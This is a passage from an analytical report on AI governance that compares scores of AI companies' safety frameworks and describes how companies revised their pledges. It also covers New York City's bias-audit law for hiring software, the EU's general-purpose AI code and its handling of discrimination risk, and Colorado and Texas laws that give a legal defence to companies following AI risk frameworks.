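These scores measure the quality of a company's promises, so a company can score well and still break them. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that usually reports test results, although its framework had committed it to sharing those results. A careless company with a good drafting team would also outscore a cautious one that writes little. The study's main conclusion is that the frameworks are too vague to hold companies accountable, because outsiders can't use them to predict what a company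 will do or to show afterwards that it did something else. Legislators in California and the European Union have nonetheless begun to write company frameworks into law.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, which had asked NIST for red lines in 2024, uses more evidence. For the July 2026 edition of its index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, benchmark results, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. It sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, with no fixed weights, and the institute averaged the grades.

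Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. The table shows the results alongside the scores from the two earlier studies. A dash means the researchers did not assess the company.

| Company | White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66 out of 4.3) |
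| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | – | – | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | – | – | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) |

The three exercises rank companies in a fairly similar order, with Anthropic and OpenAI at or near the top each time. However, all three are biased because they reward companies for publishing. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often cannot tell whether a company does little or just discloses little, and that it has to take official reports as true.

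Its index does include some evidence about results, in a domain on current harms that covers how models perform on safety benchmarks and how companies have dealt with serious incidents. xAI failed that domain, and reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people, including minors. This is closer to the harm that the Berkeley researchers had described to NIST than anything in the other two studies. But the index has no separate indicator for discrimination. A general safety benchmark tests fairness as one of several qualities, and a lender whose model refused creditworthy applicants would not appear in the index.

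Two other indicators reflect the institute's own preferences. A company gains credit for completing the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit AI far beyond human ability until scientists agree it is safe. A developer could reasonably decline to endorse that call and still manage risk well.

Of the eight companies graded in both the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and its next edition in July, seven scored lower in July. Most of the changes are too small to mean much. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points, and the institute had added two indicators and a reviewer between editions. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is harder to attribute to these changes in method. Only Meta improved, after it published a more detailed framework.

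### When companies rewrite their promises

A company can avoid being accused of breaking its own framework by changing it. Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. In a February 2025 draft, xAI promised to have outside red teams test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the final version, from August, it said only that it "may" notify law enforcement, and it dropped the promise of outside testing and the draft's specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, which xAI released between the two versions, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests.

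Google DeepMind made subtler changes to its framework. Version 2.0 treated a model as dangerous if it could substantially speed up AI research, "e.g. 2x" compared with 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 compares the pace with "historical rates" and gives no number. A model that made research two and a half times faster would clearly have crossed the old threshold, but the company could dispute whether it crosses the new one. Version 3.0 also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with a reference to an appropriate "governance function". Google DeepMind may have had sound reasons, and its internal practice may not have changed, but it did not publish a justification that would let outsiders judge.

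Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first framework of this kind. Its central promise was that the company would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to stop, whatever its competitors did. Version 2.2, from May 2025, contained an exception to this promise. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had already created the same danger, since Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.

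Version 3, which Anthropic released in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described the remaining commitment as a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One of them wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

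Anthropic makes a serious argument that safety is "a collective action problem" (quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026), because the total risk depends on several developers. Suppose three companies each create a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, or about 3% in total. If one pauses, the total falls to about 2%. But if its customers and engineers move to the other two, which then build faster and create 1.5% each, the total returns to about 3% and the most cautious company has lost its influence.

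If all three companies reason this way, none will pause, and each can cite the others as the reason. A conditional promise could help if it named specific competitors and measures, because the companies could then hold one another to it. Competitors cannot rely on a promise to "consider" a pause. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all spoken in favour of slowing or pausing under some conditions, but the Future of Life Institute notes that none has offered to go first, and that nobody has defined what would start or end a pause.

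The revision also shows how hard it is to grade a safety framework. Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B- in the same index whose reviewers condemned the company's retreat. The reviewers liked the framework's detailed thresholds, its provision for outside reviews and the named officer in charge. A framework can become more thorough and less strict, and a single grade does not show both changes. A company's compliance record has the same defect, since Anthropic could comply perfectly with version 3 while doing something that version 2.2 prohibited.

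*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds that companies have set their danger thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, and warns that differences between them could start a race to the bottom. Common thresholds would make a weakened promise easy to spot, but they would not show whether companies kept their promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by independent experts for a group of governments, concludes that the effectiveness of company frameworks is uncertain, partly because little information is public and no standard external audit exists.

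*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes to fill that gap with outside auditors. They would have secure access to non-public information, which they would use to check developers' systems and practices against relevant standards and verify their safety and security claims. For example, an auditor could look at who has access to a company's model weights instead of searching its website for a description. This would resolve the central ambiguity in all three scoring exercises, but the effect of audits would depend on who has to submit to them, what the auditor may publish, and whether anyone acts on the findings. New York City has already had some experience with those questions.

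### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for jobs in the city must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The penalty is up to $1,500 per violation per day.

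On paper this answers one of the main complaints about the AI RMF. The hypothetical employer with a ratio of 0.6 would have to publish it, and a rejected woman could use it in a claim under Title VII. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so it would not stop the employer from using the software.

Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer therefore needs an audit if the software alone chooses whom to interview, but not if a recruiter gives the software's score and the applicant's CV equal weight and never lets the score overrule other conclusions. The same model could be subject to the law at one firm and exempt at another, and applicants would have no way of knowing. Nobody outside the firm reviews its decision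 about whether the law applies unless the city investigates.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices. They did this in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each search. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students did not apply for any of the jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants.

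The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted a report. The researchers then emailed employers to ask whether their search had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city.

The 95% of employers with no report were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer may not use hiring software, may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or may be waiting for an auditor. It may also have commissioned an audit and hidden the results. Researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that do not, because only the employer knows whether the law covers it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The White House scores have a similar problem,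 though New York's rules, unlike the White House commitments, are compulsory.

Of the 386 ratios in the published audit reports, only nine fell below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But some auditors interviewed for Groves and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024), whose findings Wright and colleagues summarise, thought that many or even most tools on the market failed the rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then did not post the audit.

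Selective publication could easily produce this pattern. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half of the tools fail. If all 50 employers with good results publish them but only two of the others do, the public sees 52 reports, about 4% of which show a failure, although the true failure rate is 50%. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that this happened, but they found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before their study began.

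An employer may have a financial reason to hide a bad result, since applicants and federal regulators could use it as evidence of discrimination. Posting nothing risks a city fine, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case can cost far more. The law has no safe harbour to protect employers that publish honestly from liability. Employers with the most biased tools therefore have the strongest reason to publish nothing, which is the opposite of what the city intended.

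Even the good reports did little to help applicants. The students often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages, and none of the reports explained the numbers well enough to help applicants decide whether to apply. Auditors could leave out any group that made up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for very small groups are unreliable. Employers omitted about a fifth of the ratios for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups.

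Publication remained uncommon. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, 16 months after the law took effect. They found 44 reports, and audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Their search was much broader than the Cornell students' and covered a later period, so the low numbers in 2023 were not due only to the students' sample or the law's first few months.

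In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the city's AI hiring law in its first two years. The review found the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department depended on complaints, but staff at the city's helpline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring software. The department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits.

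Those 17 were potential violations, which the city has not proved. The Comptroller's staff could also learn little about employers that had published nothing, including all those that had decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law did not cover them. But because the staff had access to the department and could repeat its work, they could establish that it often missed faults even in documents that employers had posted publicly.

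The department accepted most of the recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, where appropriate, to enforce the law. An inspector who watches a recruiter use the software can see how much the recruiter relies on the score, which the employer's website would not show.

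## Discrimination and catastrophe in the EU's code for general-purpose AI

The European Union imposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose AI, then offered them a voluntary code on how to fulfil those duties. Signatories with highly advanced models must assess a short list of risks. Early drafts of that list included large-scale discrimination alongside weapons and loss of control, but the final version omits discrimination.

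### An optional code with binding duties behind it

The duties come from the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under Article 55, developers of models "with systemic risk" must test those models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add other models, for instance if they have a large number of users.

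Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code, and more than 1,400 people from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments took part. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last chapter deals with systemic risk.

A developer that does not sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. If a developer signs, the Commission's AI Office focuses on whether it follows the code, and may count its commitments in its favour when setting a fine. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

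The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission said that in the first year the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine developers. EPIC had complained that companies could ignore NIST's guidance without consequences. The EU's code is also voluntary, but developers that don't follow it must still comply with the law behind it.

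### How discrimination left the compulsory list

In the first draft, from late 2024, the experts named six systemic risks: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control, the use of AI to automate AI research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination (DLA Piper, *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*). Even then, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, objected that the list favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harm to fundamental rights that researchers had already documented (CDT, 2024).

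The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has five compulsory risks, because the experts moved automated AI research under loss of human oversight. They kept "large-scale, illegal discrimination", which they said could arise if many organisations used a model to make important decisions about people, or if many companies built products on the model and passed on its illegal patterns. The developer would have had to define and justify a level of discrimination that it considered unacceptable.

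In March 2025 the experts published a third draft with four compulsory risks. They moved discrimination to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration" and required defined risk levels only for the compulsory four. The table shows how the last three versions treated the main risks.

| Risk | Second draft | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
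| Large-scale cyberattacks | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Harmful manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Optional | Developer considers it, then decides whether it is systemic |
| Privacy, sexual images of children, sexual images without consent | Developer considers them | Optional | Developer considers them, then decides whether they are systemic |

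The code included loss of control, which NIST had left out of its generative AI profile in 2024 despite requests from frontier-safety researchers. Markus Anderljung, one of the code's vice-chairs, had signed GovAI's request to NIST that year. But the experts did not need to remove discrimination to make room for loss of control, since the second draft listed both.

### The protests

On 25 March 2025 the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. They included members of the European Parliament from several parties and the Spanish minister who had represented the EU's governments. *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) reported that they insisted that making these tests voluntary "was never the intention" of the deal. They called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow a law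 through a code of practice. *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (Dutch News, 2025) quoted the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak, a signatory, as writing that "fundamental rights and democracy are not voluntary."

The letter's first signatory, the politician Brando Benifei, told Meyer he thought pressure from the United States had played a part. A member of the Commission had already said that the EU could not trade away human rights to please the Trump administration. Marietje Schaake, one of the experts, welcomed the letter's suggestions.

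Campaign groups sent Virkkunen a letter of their own, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). Its signatories included the children's charity 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, which defends free expression. They argued that the third draft let a developer choose which risks to examine instead of requiring it to look for the risks its model posed. They added that outside assessors would not correct this choice, because they had to examine only the risks the developer had selected.

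The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued for checking models themselves by comparing them to car engines. Its director said regulators set safety standards for an engine and do not separately certify every vehicle built around it. The comparison suits defects that appear in every product built on a model, such as a tendency to mark down a dialect. It suits hiring software less well, because the same model may treat women fairly with one employer's instructions and unfairly with another's.

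### The drafters' reasons, and objections from industry

According to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the experts made the change partly because they thought risks such as discrimination were "better addressed" through other parts of the AI Act and other laws, including those on data protection and large online platforms. They also read the Act as covering only risks that result from the special abilities of the most advanced models.

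Another reason was practical. The campaign groups quoted the experts as wanting to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) describes a workshop where a participant spoke of easing the demands on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on new products. This is the weakest reason for dropping discrimination in particular, because the code copied the gaps in the companies' frameworks. The campaign groups found that all but one of the frameworks the experts cited made no serious attempt to address human rights or child abuse material.

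Hugging Face, which runs the largest platform for sharing AI models, warned in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, that work on the listed risks would draw effort away from risks better supported by recent evidence. It repeated its objection to the list in its comments on the third draft. Its position was close to CDT's, but the two wanted different remedies. CDT wanted stronger duties on developers to protect rights, while Hugging Face wanted the experts to rethink a method that examined models without regard to how people use them.

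Meta, which develops the Llama models, refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. At the same time, campaigners complained that the code fell short of the Act. Both could be right about different passages, since Meta objected to the whole code and the campaigners mainly to its list of risks.

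### What signatories must do

The final text is a compromise. Before releasing a model, a signatory must assess all four compulsory risks. It writes scenarios of how each harm could happen, gathers evidence, tests the model and estimates the risk, then compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It reports the outcome to the AI Office.

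A signatory must also look for other systemic risks, starting from risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It "will draw upon" a list of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy and sexual images made without consent. It then checks whether each candidate is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale to the products that other companies build. A risk with all three of these essential characteristics goes through the same analysis as the four compulsory risks.

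This is stronger than the third draft because a signatory can no longer leave discrimination out of the exercise entirely. But a signatory can still conclude that discrimination by its model is not systemic, and the code then does not require it to measure that discrimination further. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported that Benifei and Michael McNamara, who jointly led the Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the text as a "first level of protection".

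Like NIST's framework, the code lets developers set their own limits, but it gives the AI Office a much better view of what they do. The office receives each signatory's full safety framework and must get any update within five business days. Signatories have to explain what changed in each update and why, which Google DeepMind did not do when it rewrote its thresholds. At least once a year, they must also record any breaches of their own framework. The public sees far less, because signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

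### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list, so they have to satisfy the Commission in other ways for any models they offer in the EU.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It supported that chapter but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an "over-reach", according to Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*. xAI's case shows the effect of the shorter list, because people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people, a harm that a signatory considers but may decide is not systemic.

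It is also hard for outsiders to check whether a signatory is following the code. Mistral signed the code, which commits developers of the most advanced models to adopt a safety framework, but it still had no public framework in the summer of 2026. This is not necessarily a breach, because signatories must give the full document only to the AI Office.

### Whether the Act's definition justifies the shorter list

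The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Suppose 500 employers use hiring tools built on one new model, and each interviews 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, like the hypothetical employer in the civil-rights section. At the men's rate, each employer would have interviewed 120 more women, so 60,000 women lose an interview across the 500. This is a large harm to a fundamental right. But if an older, weaker model had the same bias and the same customers, the same number of women would lose an interview. On the experts' reading, the risk therefore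 falls outside the definition because it is not specific to advanced abilities, whereas on the lawmakers' reading, the model's reach is enough to bring the risk within it.

The word "specific" supports the experts. Their chairs called it the core of the definition in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face these duties, and worried that hundreds of models would soon pass the computing threshold. That worry is a good reason to raise the threshold but a poor reason to shorten the list, since a law can place many duties on a few companies.

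Other parts of the Act support the lawmakers. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists harmful bias and discrimination among the systemic risks that models could pose. A recital cannot override an article, but this one makes it hard to believe that Parliament meant to exclude discrimination. The Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk because of its number of users. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues gave the example of DeepSeek's R1, which fell below the computing threshold according to its maker. If the Commission classified R1 on this basis, it would be odd to ignore harms that come from the model's popularity.

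CDT also challenged the assumption that bias is unrelated to advanced abilities. It cited research finding that larger language models understood African-American English better than smaller ones, yet could be more prejudiced against people who used it. This finding about one dialect does not show that all discrimination belongs on the list, but it does mean that a developer cannot assume, without testing, that a new model's bias is unrelated to its abilities.

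The definition therefore justifies asking whether a model's bias is systemic, as the final text does, but not treating the question as optional, as the third draft did. The remaining weakness is that the developer answers first and has a commercial reason to say no, though the AI Office can ask to see its reasoning. The European Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. If the court sided with the lawmakers, a developer that had followed the code in good faith could still have broken the law.

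### The rules for hiring and credit

The experts' other main argument was that separate rules would deal with discrimination. This argument is reasonable for hiring. The AI Act classes AI systems used in employment and in judging people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their suppliers must manage risks, check their data for bias, and make sure people can oversee the systems. A supplier knows what its software is used for and can measure how many women it selects, whereas the developer of the underlying model may not know that employers are using it.

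CDT found several gaps in this protection:

- Many products built on a general model are not high-risk, and the Act may then require nothing about discrimination from their suppliers.
- Only public bodies and some private ones must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it.
- A supplier has to deal only with risks that it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own system or by giving its customers information. Bias that comes from the underlying model may escape.
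- The law on large online platforms requires assessments of risks to rights, but only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

CDT may overstate the problem of bias in the underlying model, since a supplier can test its finished product and switch to another model if the results are bad. But a supplier cannot clean the original developer's training data, and the third draft did not require developers to tell suppliers how they had looked for bias. Existing laws are also an inconsistent reason for leaving a risk off the list. Hacking is already a crime, yet the experts still made it compulsory to assess the risk of cyberattacks, presumably because developers can reduce that risk in ways the police cannot. Developers can also reduce bias in training data in ways that law enforcement cannot.

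The argument has weakened further since 2025 because the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, are late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act known as the Digital Omnibus, and the EU's institutions agreed on them on 7 May 2026. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), the rules for hiring and credit now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028. The experts could not have known about the delay when they moved discrimination off the list. Employers must still obey Europe's ordinary laws against discrimination, but suppliers of hiring software will have no duty under the AI Act to look for bias for 16 months longer than planned.

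The same changes strengthened protection against another harm that the experts had left off the compulsory list. They added bans aimed at AI-generated sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, which take effect on 2 December 2026. They added no comparable protection against discrimination. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. The Office will have to judge whether the high-risk rules make up for the shorter list several months before suppliers of hiring software have to follow those rules.

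## State laws that give voluntary frameworks legal force

EPIC warned NIST in 2022 that companies could ignore the AI RMF, or falsely claim to follow it, without consequences. Colorado and Texas have since passed laws that offer a defence in court to organisations that follow a recognised framework such as NIST's. California and New York have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them.

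### Colorado's law of 2024

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, important decisions about people in fields such as jobs, lending, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024, and it was due to apply from 1 February 2026. Companies would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in impact, even if unintended, as well as in treatment.

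An employer using such a system would have had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact every year and tell applicants about it. Rejected applicants would have received the main reasons for the decision and a chance to appeal. An employer that discovered its system had discriminated would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general. Employers with fewer than 50 staff would have been exempt from the programme and the assessment under certain conditions.

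Legislators used the AI RMF in two places. First, a company's programme had to be reasonable in light of the AI RMF, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or a comparable framework. Second, following recognised frameworks could help excuse a company that had broken the law. Dhiman explains that ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, and that accredited bodies can certify organisations that meet them.

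### How the defence would have worked

An affirmative defence is a reason to excuse a defendant even though the other side has proved its case, and the defendant has to establish it. Suppose the attorney general had sued the hypothetical employer whose software selects women at 0.6 times the rate of men because it marks people down for career gaps. The case would have gone roughly like this:

1. The attorney general brings the case. Nobody else could enforce the act, so a rejected woman would have had to complain to the state or sue under a different law.
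2. The employer claims a presumption that it used reasonable care. It earns this by meeting the act's own requirements, such as the programme and the yearly assessment. The attorney general can overturn the presumption with evidence, for example a report showing that managers knew about the gap and did nothing.
3. If the state proves a violation, the employer turns to the defence. It must show that it discovered and cured the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review.
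4. It must also show that it otherwise complied with the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or with another framework that the act or the attorney general accepted.

The AI RMF allows an employer to measure the ratio of 0.6, document it and accept it, but an employer that did so would have failed at step 3. An employer that repaired its software but followed no framework would have failed at step 4.

Under step 4, a company relying on the named documents had to follow both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, because the text joins them with "and". Law firms usually describe the defence as open to companies that followed either one. A judge would also have had to decide what it means to comply with the AI RMF, since NIST tells users that the framework's actions are not a checklist and that they may choose among its categories. The attorney general had the power to write rules on this.

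The act also referred to the "latest version" of the AI RMF, so if NIST had rewritten its framework, the conditions for a defence in Colorado would have changed without a vote in the state legislature.

### Delay, lawsuit and repeal

Colorado businesses had opposed the bill from the start. The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce's *2024 Legislative Session Recap* (2024) criticized its heavy disclosure requirements and the lack of any opportunity to cure a violation. The defence helped companies that fixed problems they had found themselves, but the act gave them no grace period to fix problems the attorney general found. Polis echoed the chamber's concerns in a public letter but signed the bill.

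In a special session in August 2025, Colorado legislators postponed the start of the state's AI law to 30 June 2026, according to a later update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024). That October, Governor Polis set up a working group to find a replacement for the law. The group published a proposal in mid-March 2026, and the legislature adopted it almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

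Pressure also came from outside the state. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the 2024 act, and the federal government asked to join the case on xAI's side. Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act* suggests that the repeal was probably a response to the lawsuit, the federal government's request, and a December 2025 executive order that had criticised the Colorado law. The dates only partly support this, because the working group started before the order and finished before the lawsuit, though the lawsuit may have hurried legislators.

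Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the 2024 act was due to start. The bill removed the defence, which no court ever applied because the 2024 act never took effect. It also removed the duties that the defence would have softened, so companies will not have to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme, assess impact or report discrimination to the state. Shook, Hardy & Bacon consider the loss of the defence less significant than it looks.

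The new law mainly gives rights to the people affected by a decision. From 1 January 2027, a company must tell people if software will materially influence an important decision about them. Within 30 days of turning someone down, it must explain what part the software played. The person can ask for the software's name and the types of data used, correct factual errors, and have a trained human reconsider the case "to the extent commercially reasonable".

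A rejected woman would learn more under Colorado's new law than from anything in the AI RMF. The law also reaches further than New York City's audit rules, which do not apply if a recruiter gives the software's score no more weight than the CV. Colorado's law applies if the score was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. But it does not require anyone to calculate the ratio of 0.6, so a woman may learn that software helped to reject her without learning that it rejects women unusually often.

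Representatives of the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition testified for the replacement, according to a hearing record (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). They may have preferred it, or thought it was the best law they could still get after two years of negotiation.

### The Texas version

Texas legislators began with a bill much like Colorado's and cut it down. Governor Greg Abbott signed the resulting law, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, describe it as limiting punishment to a few intentional harms while widening the state's power to investigate.

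The Texas law forbids developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to prove intent. State law already banned intentional discrimination, as Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be...Texas* (2025) points out. The table compares the Texas law's defence with the one Colorado repealed.

| | Colorado, 2024 act (repealed) | Texas, 2025 act |
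|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove about discrimination | Lack of reasonable care, or breach of another duty in the act | Intent to discriminate unlawfully |
| Presumption of reasonable care | Only for companies that met the act's requirements | For every company |
| Framework | AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or an accepted alternative | NIST's Generative AI Profile, or another recognised framework |
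| When the company needs a framework | Always | Only if it found the violation through its own internal review |
| Is a cure part of the defence? | Yes | No, but the state must first allow 60 days to fix the problem |

Ferraro and Saber write that a company can defend itself under the Texas law by discovering a violation or by substantially complying with NIST's profile. Under the law's text, however, substantial compliance protects a company only if its internal review also discovered the violation. A company that found the violation through feedback or a red-team test does not need to follow any framework to use the defence. The Texas defence therefore gives companies a weaker reason to adopt NIST's guidance than Colorado's did.

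The document is also an odd choice for hiring, since a tool that ranks applicants may not be generative. A company could probably use the main AI RMF instead, as "another" recognised framework.

The hypothetical employer would hardly need a defence in Texas, because its ratio of 0.6 would not break the state's AI law unless the attorney general could show that someone intended to disadvantage women. The defence matters in rarer cases, such as when a review finds that a manager deliberately set up the software to screen out older applicants. A company that neither fixes a violation nor has a defence can owe up to $200,000 for each violation that a court considers impossible to cure.

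Texas does make it easier for the state to get information about a company's AI systems. After a single complaint, the attorney general can demand a system's performance metrics and known limitations. An employer that had followed the AI RMF and recorded its ratio might have to hand over that ratio, which could help the state even where the result breaks no Texas AI law. The act also overrides local rules on AI, so no Texas city can copy New York City's audit law.

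### Whether a defence becomes a shield

Civil-rights critics fear that this kind of defence lets a company answer evidence of discrimination by producing paperwork. NIST's AI RMF leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, so if a state excused any company that used the framework, a company would have a legal right to discriminate up to a limit it chose itself.

Colorado's 2024 act offered a narrower defence. A company had to cure the violation and bore the burden of proof. It could use the defence only against the attorney general, so the defence would not have applied if a woman sued under Title VII or Colorado's own anti-discrimination law.

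The weak point was the word "cures", which the act did not define. Suppose the employer used its software for a year before a review found the penalty for career gaps, then switched to the version that selects 250 women in every 1,000 instead of 180. Future applicants would benefit, but about 70 of every 1,000 women who had already applied would have missed an interview because of the old version. If a court accepted the new software as a cure, the employer would have owed the state nothing, and those women would have had to bring their own cases.

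Companies wanted the defence because the possible penalties were large and "reasonable care" was vague. Colorado's consumer protection act allows fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). If a court counted each of the employer's 820 rejected women as a violation, the maximum fine would be $16.4 million. In 2024, Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law* listed the AI law's "strong safe harbors" among the good news for business.

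Defenders argue that companies will use a voluntary framework only if they gain something from it. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) offers some support, since it describes how the defence "shaped many compliance budgets" before the act applied. Jones Walker is a law firm that advises on such programmes, and spending on compliance does not necessarily reduce discrimination. But few other sources show that a reward led companies to spend money on a framework. The firm now advises clients to keep their programmes as sound governance, although Colorado no longer rewards having one.

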